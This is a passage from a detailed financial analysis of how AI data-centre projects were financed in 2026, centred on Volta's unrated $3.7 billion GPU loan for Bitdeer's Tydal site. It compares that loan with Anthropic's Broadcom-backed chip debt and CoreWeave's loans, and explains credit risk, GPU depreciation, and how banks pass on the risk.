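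If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If a sale doesn't cover what the senior investors are still owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the final structure.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
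| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The news site Semafor had given different figures in June. It reported a total of $36 billion, of which $31 billion had Broadcom's support and would pay 4.75% to 5%. The other $4.6 billion was backed only by Anthropic's credit, and a rate of 8.75% to 9% was under discussion.

The earlier figures came from the negotiations, while Epoch AI's come from its August account of the completed deal. Between the two accounts, the supported debt fell by about $1 billion and the difference in interest rates narrowed from about 4 percentage points to 2.75. Some of the remaining confusion arises because $34.5 billion is often rounded to $35 billion.

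Broadcom's promise was worth even less than 2.75 points. Epoch AI points out that the A2 investors also get their money back before the B investors do, so they would have accepted a lower rate even without Broadcom.

On Volta's $3.7 billion GPU loan, 2.75 percentage points would come to about $102 million in the first year. That is a generous estimate of what Volta could have saved with a similar backstop from Nvidia. Nvidia would probably have wanted something in return. Google, for example, received rights to buy shares in the bitcoin miner TeraWulf when it supported one of TeraWulf's leases.

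A backstop also leaves the risk in the financial system. Semafor compares Broadcom's role to that of the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When rating agencies downgraded the insurers, the insured bonds lost their high ratings too. Volta's lenders would at least know that they were relying on Anthropic, and would earn a higher return for taking that risk.

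Anthropic's credit risk cannot explain the whole 11%. Investors in the B notes accepted 8.5%, even though they rank behind $30 billion of other debt. Volta's lenders demanded roughly 3 percentage points more for a loan that also ultimately depends on Anthropic. Rising interest rates probably account for some of the difference, since the B notes pay a fixed rate that investors agreed to months earlier. The rest must come from Volta, its project and the state of the market.

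### How creditworthy Anthropic is

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That was nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, although Nolan (2026) notes that growth had slowed in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

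Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to $5 billion of computing it bought at short notice. The purchase is partly good news for a supplier such as Volta, because it means Anthropic needs more computing than its long contracts provide.

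KBRA gave Anthropic its BB+ rating in June, before the Broadcom-supported deal closed. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), which draws on documents obtained by the Financial Times, explains that KBRA saw Anthropic's revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow, so it used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June because its partners and special-purpose companies had borrowed the money.

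Anthropic has since raised $119.5 billion by selling shares to the public and to private investors in November. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that managers of large bond funds still expected a rating in the BB range. None of the three biggest agencies had published a rating by 23 November. Blackstone, which had helped finance Anthropic's chips, had also stopped expecting an investment-grade rating, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026).

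Investors worry about Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, most of them for computing. Radar Digital found in the prospectus that the spending is spread over much longer than the two years one fund manager mentioned. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic can easily pay that, since it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit even before the share sale. About $186.2 billion of the commitments are in contracts that Anthropic can cancel or whose conditions it has yet to meet.

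The later years are harder to judge. Anthropic must pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year, the rest comes to about $117 billion a year, while revenue at the third quarter's pace would be $68 billion a year, so Anthropic must keep growing quickly or use up its cash. Volta's lenders would be exposed until 2032, and they have much more reason to worry about a missed payment in 2031 than in 2027, when the risk is small.

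### A borrower without a record

Volta's lack of a track record seems to have added surprisingly little to the price. Its offered spread was only 75 to 100 basis points higher than CoreWeave's in August, which amounts to $28 million to $37 million a year in extra interest on the GPU loan. Volta had never opened a data centre, whereas CoreWeave had been renting out GPUs for years and had itself guaranteed the August debt.

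Lenders may have charged Volta more for its inexperience than is apparent from its spread. Volta's reported customer contract lasts about as long as its debt, while CoreWeave's contracts average only three years. The longer contract may have lowered Volta's spread, offsetting part of the increase for inexperience.

CoreWeave's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the company might be unable to honour it if several large customers stopped paying at once. CoreWeave's debts reached $47.5 billion at the end of September, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026), and the cost of insuring them against default hit a record in November.

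A track record matters more for getting the computers to work. Cape Fear Advisors found that under CoreWeave's contracts, the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. If Volta's contract is similar, Anthropic could owe nothing if Volta failed to connect the chips properly, even if Anthropic was able to pay. CoreWeave has done this work many times, but Volta's team has not yet built a site like Tydal together.

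The $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore, the Indonesian project that Nvidia supports, suggests that a strong supporter can make up for a weak borrower. Voltgrid News puts the loan's spread at 330 basis points, about half of Volta's. However, ZanKore's banks missed their target for selling the loan, so investors may have wanted a higher spread.

### An unfinished building

Lenders to a data centre under construction can lose money even if the tenant is financially sound, because the tenant pays nothing until the building is ready to use. TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% for Lake Mariner, a data centre project that will serve Anthropic. Google supports the tenant's lease, and TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings. Epoch AI's analyst thinks investors still wanted extra interest because of possible delays and the limits on Google's support.

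Lake Mariner's rate is 2 percentage points higher than the rate on the A2 debt for Anthropic's chips. This difference is a very loose upper limit on how much construction risk adds to the rate, because the two deals are also supported by different companies and secured by different collateral.

Some bond investors were comfortable funding unfinished projects in the spring. Mike Talaga of the asset manager Janus Henderson told The Information for its article *How CoreWeave Seduced the Bond Market*, "We’re OK taking construction risk because the demand is behind it." Strong demand reduces the risk that nobody will want the building, but a data hall that opens six months late still earns nothing for those six months.

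Tydal was much further along than a new site. In mid-October, its first half was due in 11 weeks, and the builders were converting a campus that already had power. Construction risk therefore probably explains only a small part of an interest rate that would last six years, unless the lenders doubted Bitdeer's schedule.

CoreWeave also borrows before its chips are running. Its December loan will buy GPUs for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, and the money stays in an escrow account until CoreWeave needs it. The Broadcom-supported deal releases money in about 16 stages as chips arrive. Both arrangements limit lenders' losses from a delay, and Volta's lenders could have asked for the same protection.

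### No credit rating

Volta was the only unrated borrower in the table and also the only new one, so it is hard to tell how much each factor added to the loan's cost. Together with everything else specific to Volta, the two factors added 75 to 100 basis points to the August spread. A rating alone would therefore probably have saved Volta less than one percentage point.

A rating would not have made Volta's loan investment grade. Anthropic's payments were to repay the debt, and KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+, which is below investment grade. An agency would have had trouble justifying a higher grade for the loan. A rating would have helped mainly by letting more funds buy the loan.

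Lenders also do not rely on credit ratings alone. CoreWeave's May and August loans had the same ratings, Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch, but investors wanted a percentage point more in August. The market may have changed, but the contracts behind the August loan give good reason to suspect that investors saw a risk the ratings did not capture.

### What the chips will be worth

The contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier loans of this kind lasted at least as long as the debt, according to Kirkland (2026), the law firm that advised on CoreWeave's August loan. The August loan runs two years longer than its contracts, so for those two years lenders depend on CoreWeave renewing the contracts or renting the same ageing chips to somebody else.

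CoreWeave (2026) presents this as evidence of "lender confidence in long-term GPU demand". The loan did attract more orders than CoreWeave needed, but only after the spread had risen. Investors were willing to take a risk on older chips in return for the higher spread and a guarantee from the parent, and they would cover only 70% of the cost of the GPUs, to leave room for a fall in value.

How long GPUs last matters a great deal to Volta's lenders, and Cleary Gottlieb gives two estimates, seven years and three. The table below assumes that the equipment costs $4 billion, loses the same amount of value every year and secures a loan repaid in six equal yearly payments.

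| End of year | Debt left | Equipment value with a seven-year life | Equipment value with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2 | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | $2.1 billion | $2.3 billion | Nothing |
| 4 | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | Nothing |
| 5 | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | Nothing |

If the chips last seven years, they are always worth slightly more than the debt. If they last three, they are worth about $1.4 billion less than the debt after two years, and the lenders have no useful collateral after three. Even the seven-year column overstates what the chips would fetch in a forced sale, because a buyer would expect a discount for having to remove the machines or take over the building.

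The chips' resale value matters to the lenders only if Anthropic's contract ends early, and rental prices would then matter too. If Anthropic left after three years and Volta found other customers for all the chips, those customers would have to pay $4.19 per GPU-hour to cover rent, electricity and debt payments of about $1.3 billion in the fourth year. Anthropic would have been paying about $5.28 per GPU-hour.

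Volta could therefore keep up its payments if prices for three-year-old chips had fallen by a fifth or less, though a fall of a fifth would leave nothing for staff or maintenance. A larger fall is plausible because newer chips usually do more work for the same money and electricity, so owners of old ones have to charge less.

Rental prices may hold up for longer if computing stays scarce. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term purchases suggest it was very scarce in the summer of 2026, and a lab that cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones. But 李 warns that the value of GPUs as collateral depends on demand, new technology and how easily owners can resell them. All three could get worse at the same time, and this could happen just as Volta loses its customer.

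The August loan's spread was 100 basis points higher than in May, which also gives a rough limit on what lenders charge for this risk, since part of the increase came from the weaker market. Volta's longer contract should have reduced the charge, but lenders might have offset this if they were financing more of the equipment.

### A weaker market

CoreWeave's two loans against Meta contracts are the best measure of how the market changed. The customer and structure were similar, but the spread rose from 225 basis points in March to 300 in December. The comparison is imperfect because the loans differ in size and perhaps in their exact rating. The 75-point rise would account for less than a fifth of the difference between Volta's spread and CoreWeave's in March.

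Investors had been eager to buy AI debt in the spring. The Information reports that AI-related debt rose from 0.8% of the American high-yield bond market at the start of the year to 2.3% in April. Fund managers whose clients compare them with that market had to buy some or risk falling behind it. By the summer they had bought a lot of this debt, and companies were still offering more.

Risky borrowers probably suffered more than Meta's suppliers. CoreWeave cut its spread during the May sale but had to raise it in July for a loan with the same ratings. In early December, its new Meta loan was selling easily, but insuring CoreWeave's own debt still cost more than twice as much as in June. Lenders had become more selective about whose promises they relied on, and Volta was asking them to rely on a promise from Anthropic.

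Volta also came to market days after a gloomy forecast from Goldman's credit strategists. 李 reports that they expected about 5% of American leveraged loans (loans to companies with weak credit or heavy debts) to default in 2027. They expected lenders to recover about 56 cents on the dollar, down from 64 cents in 2022.

If 5% of a lender's loans default each year and it loses 44 cents of each dollar on those loans, it loses about 2.2% of its money a year. Volta offered roughly 7 percentage points above SOFR, including the discount, which is about three times that expected loss. At the same recovery rate, about 15% of loans like Volta's would have to default every year before lenders earned less than SOFR. Lenders were either very worried about Volta or had so many other loans to choose from that they could demand a high return.

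### Can Volta and Anthropic afford 11%?

Hock Tan argues that leading AI labs earn enough to bear expensive financing, a point Privorotsky at Goldman repeated. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. If both of Volta's loans had carried the 300-basis-point spread of CoreWeave's December loan, Volta would have saved about $128 million a year. That is under 8% of what Anthropic reportedly pays Volta, and about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A lab that urgently needs computing power would probably not give up a data centre over that amount.

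But Volta has to pay the interest, and $128 million is more than a third of the $366 million it might have left in a full year before running costs.

Volta could afford 11% interest if Anthropic paid in full. With equal yearly debt payments, interest would have to reach about 20% before rent, electricity and those payments used up all the revenue. Staff and maintenance costs would lower that limit. High interest matters mostly because it leaves Volta with less spare cash if Anthropic pays late or the data halls open late.

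The loan's high cost weakens Volta's claim that it can make capital affordable. Boada wants investors to accept the modest returns they get from railways and power lines, but Volta had to offer lenders a higher return than CoreWeave did, and it hopes to compete with CoreWeave. If CoreWeave can borrow at about 7.4% to serve its best customers, it can charge them less than Volta would and make the same profit.

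Lenders would presumably want even more than 11%, or refuse to lend, if the customer were one of the startups Volta hopes to serve. Anthropic had a BB+ rating, $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and some of the fastest revenue growth of any company, and the startups have none of these.

Volta can argue that expensive debt is better than none. A startup that can't borrow for chips has to sell shares to pay for them, which may cost its founders far more than 11% a year in the long run. Volta could also refinance once Tydal is running and Anthropic has made its first payments. CoreWeave said its March loan lowered its cost of capital further, so lenders reward a good record. But much of the reason that loan was cheap was that Meta was the customer, and CoreWeave paid far more when it borrowed in August with other customers.

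Epoch AI argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's projects, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply. But Broadcom or Google supported most of that lending. Only $4.5 billion of the chip debt depended on Anthropic alone, and Volta wanted $3.7 billion more without any such support. Its loan therefore tested the part of the market where Epoch AI has the least evidence.

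Anthropic may also come to need Volta's financing less. It could have bought Tydal's chips with about 3% of the cash it held in June, and it has more since its share sale. Renting from Volta is worth paying for while computing is scarce, because Anthropic gets computing quickly and Volta is left with the debt and the ageing chips. When the contract ends in about 2032, Anthropic may be able to borrow more cheaply than Volta, which would then have to give it a better reason to stay.

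## After the deadline, October to December 2026

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold Volta's debt on Thursday 15 October, a day after the deadline, but they had to offer investors better terms. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026), investors paid 95 cents on the dollar and will earn 650 basis points above the benchmark rate. The figures come from unnamed people who knew about the sale. JPMorgan declined to comment, and Goldman and Volta did not respond.

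The sale covered both the $1.3 billion term loan C, which the banks had guaranteed, and the $3.7 billion GPU loan, which they had not. Volta therefore seems to have avoided its most serious risk, having a lease but no money for computers. But buyers of a new loan only commit to lend, and no money moves until lawyers finish the documents and the borrower meets the lenders' conditions. It is unclear who bought Volta's debt, whether the loan has since closed and whether Bitdeer has received its letters of credit.

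### What the lower price costs Volta

The table compares the sale with the banks' first offer. The yields assume that SOFR averages 4.5%, and the cash amounts leave out fees.

| | First offer | Sale on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over SOFR | 625–650 basis points | 650 basis points |
| Price per $100 of debt | $97–$98 | $95 |
| Yield to maturity | 11.2%–11.7% | About 12.2% |
| Cash from the GPU loan | $3.60–$3.64 billion | $3.53 billion |
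| Cash from the term loan C | $1.26–$1.27 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Total discount | $100–$150 million | $251 million |

Most of the concession was in the price. The spread ended at the top of the original range, so Volta's yearly interest will be no higher than the maximum the banks first suggested. In a full year at Tydal, Volta would have about $363 million left after rent, electricity and equal debt payments, down from $366 million in the earlier estimate.

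The discount affects Volta at the start, when it has the least money. It amounts to $251 million, more than four-fifths of what Volta had raised from shareholders. Volta had presumably planned for some discount, but it would still receive $100 million less than at a price of $97.

Volta could have given lenders the same return by keeping the price at $98 and raising the spread to about 725 basis points. That would have cost it about $37 million more in the first year and lowered the ratio of available cash to debt payments, which lenders watch closely. A deeper discount doesn't change that ratio, but it reduces the money Volta receives upfront, and someone has to cover the shortfall before the computers bring in any revenue.

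Volta lost $111 million by selling the GPU loan at $95 instead of $98, enough to buy about 1,100 chips. The Business Times still reports about 36,000 chips, so Volta has apparently not cut its order. It may have had spare money in the budget, or its shareholders or suppliers may be helping.

The banks had promised Volta the money from the term loan C, so they may have had to cover part of the discount on it. Underwriting agreements usually limit how far banks can lower the price at the borrower's expense. If the limit here was $97, for example, JPMorgan and Goldman would have had to cover the other $2 per $100, or $26 million in total, probably out of their fees. If there was no such limit, Volta paid for the whole discount.

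The Business Times also reports that Volta will use the $1.3 billion to make lease payments, whereas the terms published two days before the sale describe it as collateral for letters of credit. Collateral is more likely, because it matches the letters of credit that Bitdeer announced in August. If Volta spent the money on rent, the money would run out after about five years and would no longer protect Bitdeer.

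### New protections for the lenders

Volta must now pay a penalty if it repays the debt early. Lenders are stuck with the loan if Tydal fails, but if Tydal does well, Volta can borrow more cheaply elsewhere and repay them. They then lose an investment that was paying 11% interest just when it has become safe.

The size of the penalty is not public. After two years of equal payments, Volta would owe about $2.7 billion on the GPU loan. If it could then refinance at a rate three percentage points lower, it would save about $82 million in the following year. A 2% penalty, for example, would cost it $54 million, which the savings would cover in about eight months, so the penalty would delay a refinancing but not prevent it.

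One of The Business Times' sources said the interest rate will also change if Volta gets certain credit ratings. The ratings provision that DiMauro and Hoffman mentioned before the sale therefore seems to concern Volta's rating, not Anthropic's. A good rating normally lowers the rate. A cut of half a percentage point would save Volta about $25 million a year on the full debt, which gives it a reason to seek a rating once Tydal is running.

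### Why loan funds objected

The sale annoyed the managers of collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), the biggest buyers of loans to risky companies. A CLO is a fund that owns a hundred or more loans and pays for them by selling its own debt in layers. Investors in the safest layer are paid first and earn low interest, while those at the bottom take the first losses in the hope of high returns.

Rating agencies judge a CLO's layers partly by the ratings of the loans inside, so an unrated loan is awkward for the manager, who may have to ask an agency for a private estimate or count the loan as very weak. The Business Times reports that managers also disliked lending so much to a first-time borrower in a volatile market.

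The size of Volta's debt matters because CLOs put only a small share of their money into any one company. A fund with $500 million might put in 0.5%, or $2.5 million. At that rate, it would take about 2,000 such funds to buy all $5 billion. The banks therefore probably needed buyers that could take much larger amounts, such as private credit funds and hedge funds, although CLOs may have bought some too.

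In the week of the sale, yields on CoreWeave's high-risk bonds rose above 15%, and a measure of its credit risk reached a record. The market for AI debt had begun to weaken in the summer. Octus, a credit news service, reports that debt investors were already tiring of the pace and volume of AI borrowing when the hedge fund Situational Awareness collapsed. The fund had borrowed to make large bets on suppliers to the AI industry, including CoreWeave. CoreWeave's shares closed at $60.82 on 29 July, about 60% below their high for the year.

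An investor could earn 15% from CoreWeave, an established company, or about 12% from Volta. Volta may still have been the better offer because its lenders would have first claim on new chips and on payments from Anthropic, and it has no large older debts. CoreWeave's bondholders rank behind lenders who have first claim on many of its chips and contracts.

CoreWeave's August loan is a closer comparison because chips and contracts also secured it. CoreWeave sold it at a spread of 550 basis points and a price of $96 to $97 per $100 of face value. Volta paid 100 basis points more and gave a discount $1 to $2 larger, which together made its borrowing cost 1.25 to 1.5 percentage points a year higher than CoreWeave's. The banks' first offer had implied a smaller premium for Volta's inexperience. Some of the increase reflects the worse market in October.

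### Bitdeer's results in November

Bitdeer still listed the lease when it reported its third-quarter results on 10 November. 24/7 Wall St.'s summary, *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026), gives the same figures for Tydal as in August: 121 IT megawatts for 16 years, worth $4.7 billion, or about $8 billion with the extension. Five days after the loan sale, the Swedish trade news site Evertiq had also described the work as going ahead under the Volta agreement, in *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026).

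Bitdeer's listing of the $4.7 billion lease is only weak evidence that the letters of credit exist. The lease took effect in August, before anyone had issued the letters, and it stays in force until somebody ends it. If Volta is late with the letters, Bitdeer can choose whether to terminate. Bitdeer could therefore still have listed the lease if Volta had missed the deadline and the two companies were negotiating an extension. Bitdeer never published the deadline, so it may not have passed yet.

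If Bitdeer were certain to list the lease with the letters and 80% likely to list it without them, someone who thought before 10 November that there was a 50% chance it had the letters should raise that estimate to only about 56%. The loan sale is better evidence, because it means investors agreed to provide the cash behind the letters. An announcement that Bitdeer had borrowed against the lease would be better still, since its lenders would want to see the letters first.

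Bitdeer had good reason to be patient with Volta. Its gross profit for the quarter was only $10.8 million on revenue of $320.7 million, according to Jones (2026), in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ*. Larger mining operations had used more electricity, and new machines had added depreciation. Based on Bitdeer's cost estimate, the Tydal lease should initially bring in about $52 million a quarter before depreciation. That figure is not strictly comparable with gross profit, but the lease would greatly improve Bitdeer's finances.

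Bitdeer also had less money to finish the building. Its cash, including restricted cash, fell from $496.3 million at the end of June to $213.7 million at the end of September. In August it had estimated the remaining cost of Tydal at about $500 million. It may have spent some of the cash on the site since then, which would have reduced the remaining cost, but it probably still needed the loan it had hired banks to arrange. It is unclear whether it has that loan.

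Bitdeer has expensive projects besides Tydal. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) reports that the company has secured about 332 IT megawatts for its own AI cloud, nearly three times what Volta has leased. Volta's GPU loan is about $31 million per IT megawatt, and at that price, filling all 332 megawatts with new computers would cost about $10 billion. Bitdeer may already own some of the equipment, but it is probably seeking money from the same lenders as Volta.

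Bitdeer had signed cloud contracts worth about $2.9 billion by the end of September. It warned that they might not all turn into revenue, which depends on data centres getting power, GPUs being installed and customers meeting their commitments. The warning was about Bitdeer's cloud business, but the same conditions apply to Tydal.

In August, Bitdeer was aiming to hand over the first half of the site on 31 December. It is unclear whether, in November, it still expected to meet that date. The date matters more now that Volta has sold its debt, because interest of up to about $46 million a month could start to build up before the halls open.

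### How banks reduce their exposure to AI

JPMorgan and MUFG had struggled to pass their $38 billion of Oracle-linked loans on to others, which gave JPMorgan a reason for caution unrelated to Volta. Loans that large can use up a bank's limit on exposure to one company or industry.

Suppose a bank limits its exposure to one tenant to $1 billion but has promised $1.5 billion in loans that depend on that tenant, expecting to sell the excess. If buyers are slow, it cannot make another such loan, however good. It may then sell $500 million of the debt at 98 cents on the dollar. It loses $10 million but can start lending again, and the fees on the next deal may be worth more than that. A bank that sells at a small discount may therefore still expect the borrower to repay.

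In November an unnamed seller offered a $500 million package of about a dozen AI data centre loans. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, reports that one of the loans relates to a site in OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice. A company gives such a notice when it believes events beyond its control excuse it from meeting a contract on time.

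The loans in the group averaged about $42 million and totalled $500 million, a tenth of Volta's debt. The seller could simply have needed cash or reached a limit. The prices would be more informative than the attempt to sell. Bids close to face value would suggest that investors saw Oracle's notice as an isolated problem, while very low bids would make it harder for banks to sell similar loans.

Sales like this bring no new money to a data centre, because the builder has already borrowed and only the lender it pays changes. They do affect later borrowers, because a bank that cannot sell its old loans has less room for new ones. A buyer who can get an existing loan at a discount will also expect a comparable return from a new one.

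### Insuring $100 of loans

Banks can also pass on risk through a synthetic risk transfer, in which the bank keeps its loans and pays investors to bear part of the losses. JPMorgan and Citigroup both use these contracts.

Suppose a bank has lent $10 to each of ten data centres, or $100 in total. Investors put $10 in an account and agree to cover the first $10 of losses. In return, the bank pays them $1 a year on top of the interest the account earns. If a borrower fails, the bank recovers half of that loan, so each failure costs $5.

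| Data centres that fail | Total loss | Investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | $5 | $5 | Nothing |
| Two | $10 | $10 | Nothing |
| Five | $25 | $10 | $15 |

The bank takes its compensation from the account, so it doesn't run the risk that the investors won't pay. The borrowers may never know about the arrangement, because they still deal with the same bank.

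The contract also reduces how much shareholders' money regulators require the bank to hold against losses. If the bank had to hold $10 against these loans before the transfer, it might have to hold only $2 afterwards. It could use the other $8 to support about $80 of new lending. A bank that insures its AI loans may be preparing to make more of them, so these transfers do not necessarily mean that it wants to reduce its AI lending.

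The protection works best when borrowers fail for unrelated reasons. One data centre might have a construction problem and another a bad tenant, and the investors' $10 would probably cover both. But if demand for AI computing fell sharply, many data centres could fail at the same time. The bank would then bear most of the loss, as it does in the last row of the table.

### Where the risk goes

Many of the investors in such contracts are private credit funds, which lend money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people. They can usually buy unrated debt more easily than a CLO can, and they can take large pieces of a loan in return for stricter terms. They often ask for protection like Volta's early-repayment penalty. The penalty is only weak evidence that they bought some of Volta's debt, because CLOs and hedge funds like the same protection.

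These funds are also better placed than banks to own risky loans, because their investors usually have to wait months or years to withdraw their money, while bank depositors can withdraw theirs at any time. The fund can therefore hold a loan through a bad period instead of having to sell it. Situational Awareness shows what can happen to a fund that has borrowed heavily and cannot wait.

Insurers take on the risk by investing in private credit funds and buying the safer layers of CLOs. They can also insure a bank's loans directly, promising to cover losses without depositing cash first. The bank then depends on the insurer to pay, much as investors once depended on Ambac and MBIA.

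Some of the risk comes back to the banks because they lend to the funds that finance AI, as the Bank of England has warned. In the insured loans example above, a fund could provide the $10 but borrow $6 of it from a second bank.

If the loans lose $3, the fund gets $7 back, repays the second bank's $6 and has $1 left of its own $4. Neither bank loses anything. If the loans lose $8, the fund gets $2 back. Unless the fund has other money, the second bank receives $2 of the $6 it lent and loses $4. The insurance fully protects the first bank, but banks as a group still bear half of the loss.

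The fund's own money protects the banks from small losses, so they are safer than if they had kept the whole risk. But neither bank can easily see all of the risk. The second bank may think it has lent to a fund with many different investments, when several of them depend on the same few AI companies. It may also have made its own AI loans, which would lose money at the same time.

Banks can be similarly exposed through CLOs, because they buy some of the safest layers. Those banks would lose money only after losses had wiped out the layers below. If Volta's debt made up 0.5% of a CLO's loans, even a complete loss on it would barely affect the safest layer. A private credit fund with 10% of its money in the same debt would be in much more trouble, and the bank that lent to it might be too.

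### Lenders were still buying

Volta's sale is evidence that lenders were still willing to finance AI companies. Volta was unrated and less than a year old, yet it sold $5 billion of debt in a week when CoreWeave's bonds were trading at distressed prices. The banks attracted enough buyers by raising the yield up to a percentage point.

CoreWeave's August loan had followed the same pattern. Octus cites a Financial Times report that orders reached $9 billion, about three and a half times the size of the loan, after CoreWeave improved the terms for lenders. Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect the banks to cut their orders, so real demand was probably smaller. But orders had grown because the price changed, which suggests that lenders had been holding out for a better return rather than refusing to lend.

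Even a very strong customer did not always make borrowing easy. In September, CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to make big concessions to investors, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Less than three months later, investors offered CoreWeave more than twice what it sought for a loan backed by a Meta contract. The market may have recovered in between, but CoreWeave's loan also had an investment-grade rating, while The Information cites CleanSpark as an example of how hard bond markets had become for lower-rated borrowers.

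On 22 October, a week after Volta's sale, Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, reported that the price of CoreWeave's debt had fallen again, but that analysts thought companies like it had other ways to raise money. CoreWeave can sell public shares and borrow against contracts with many customers, while Volta has one large contract, which it has already used to support this loan. A Korean neocloud's poor stock market debut that week showed that investors nervous about neocloud debt could be nervous about neocloud shares too.
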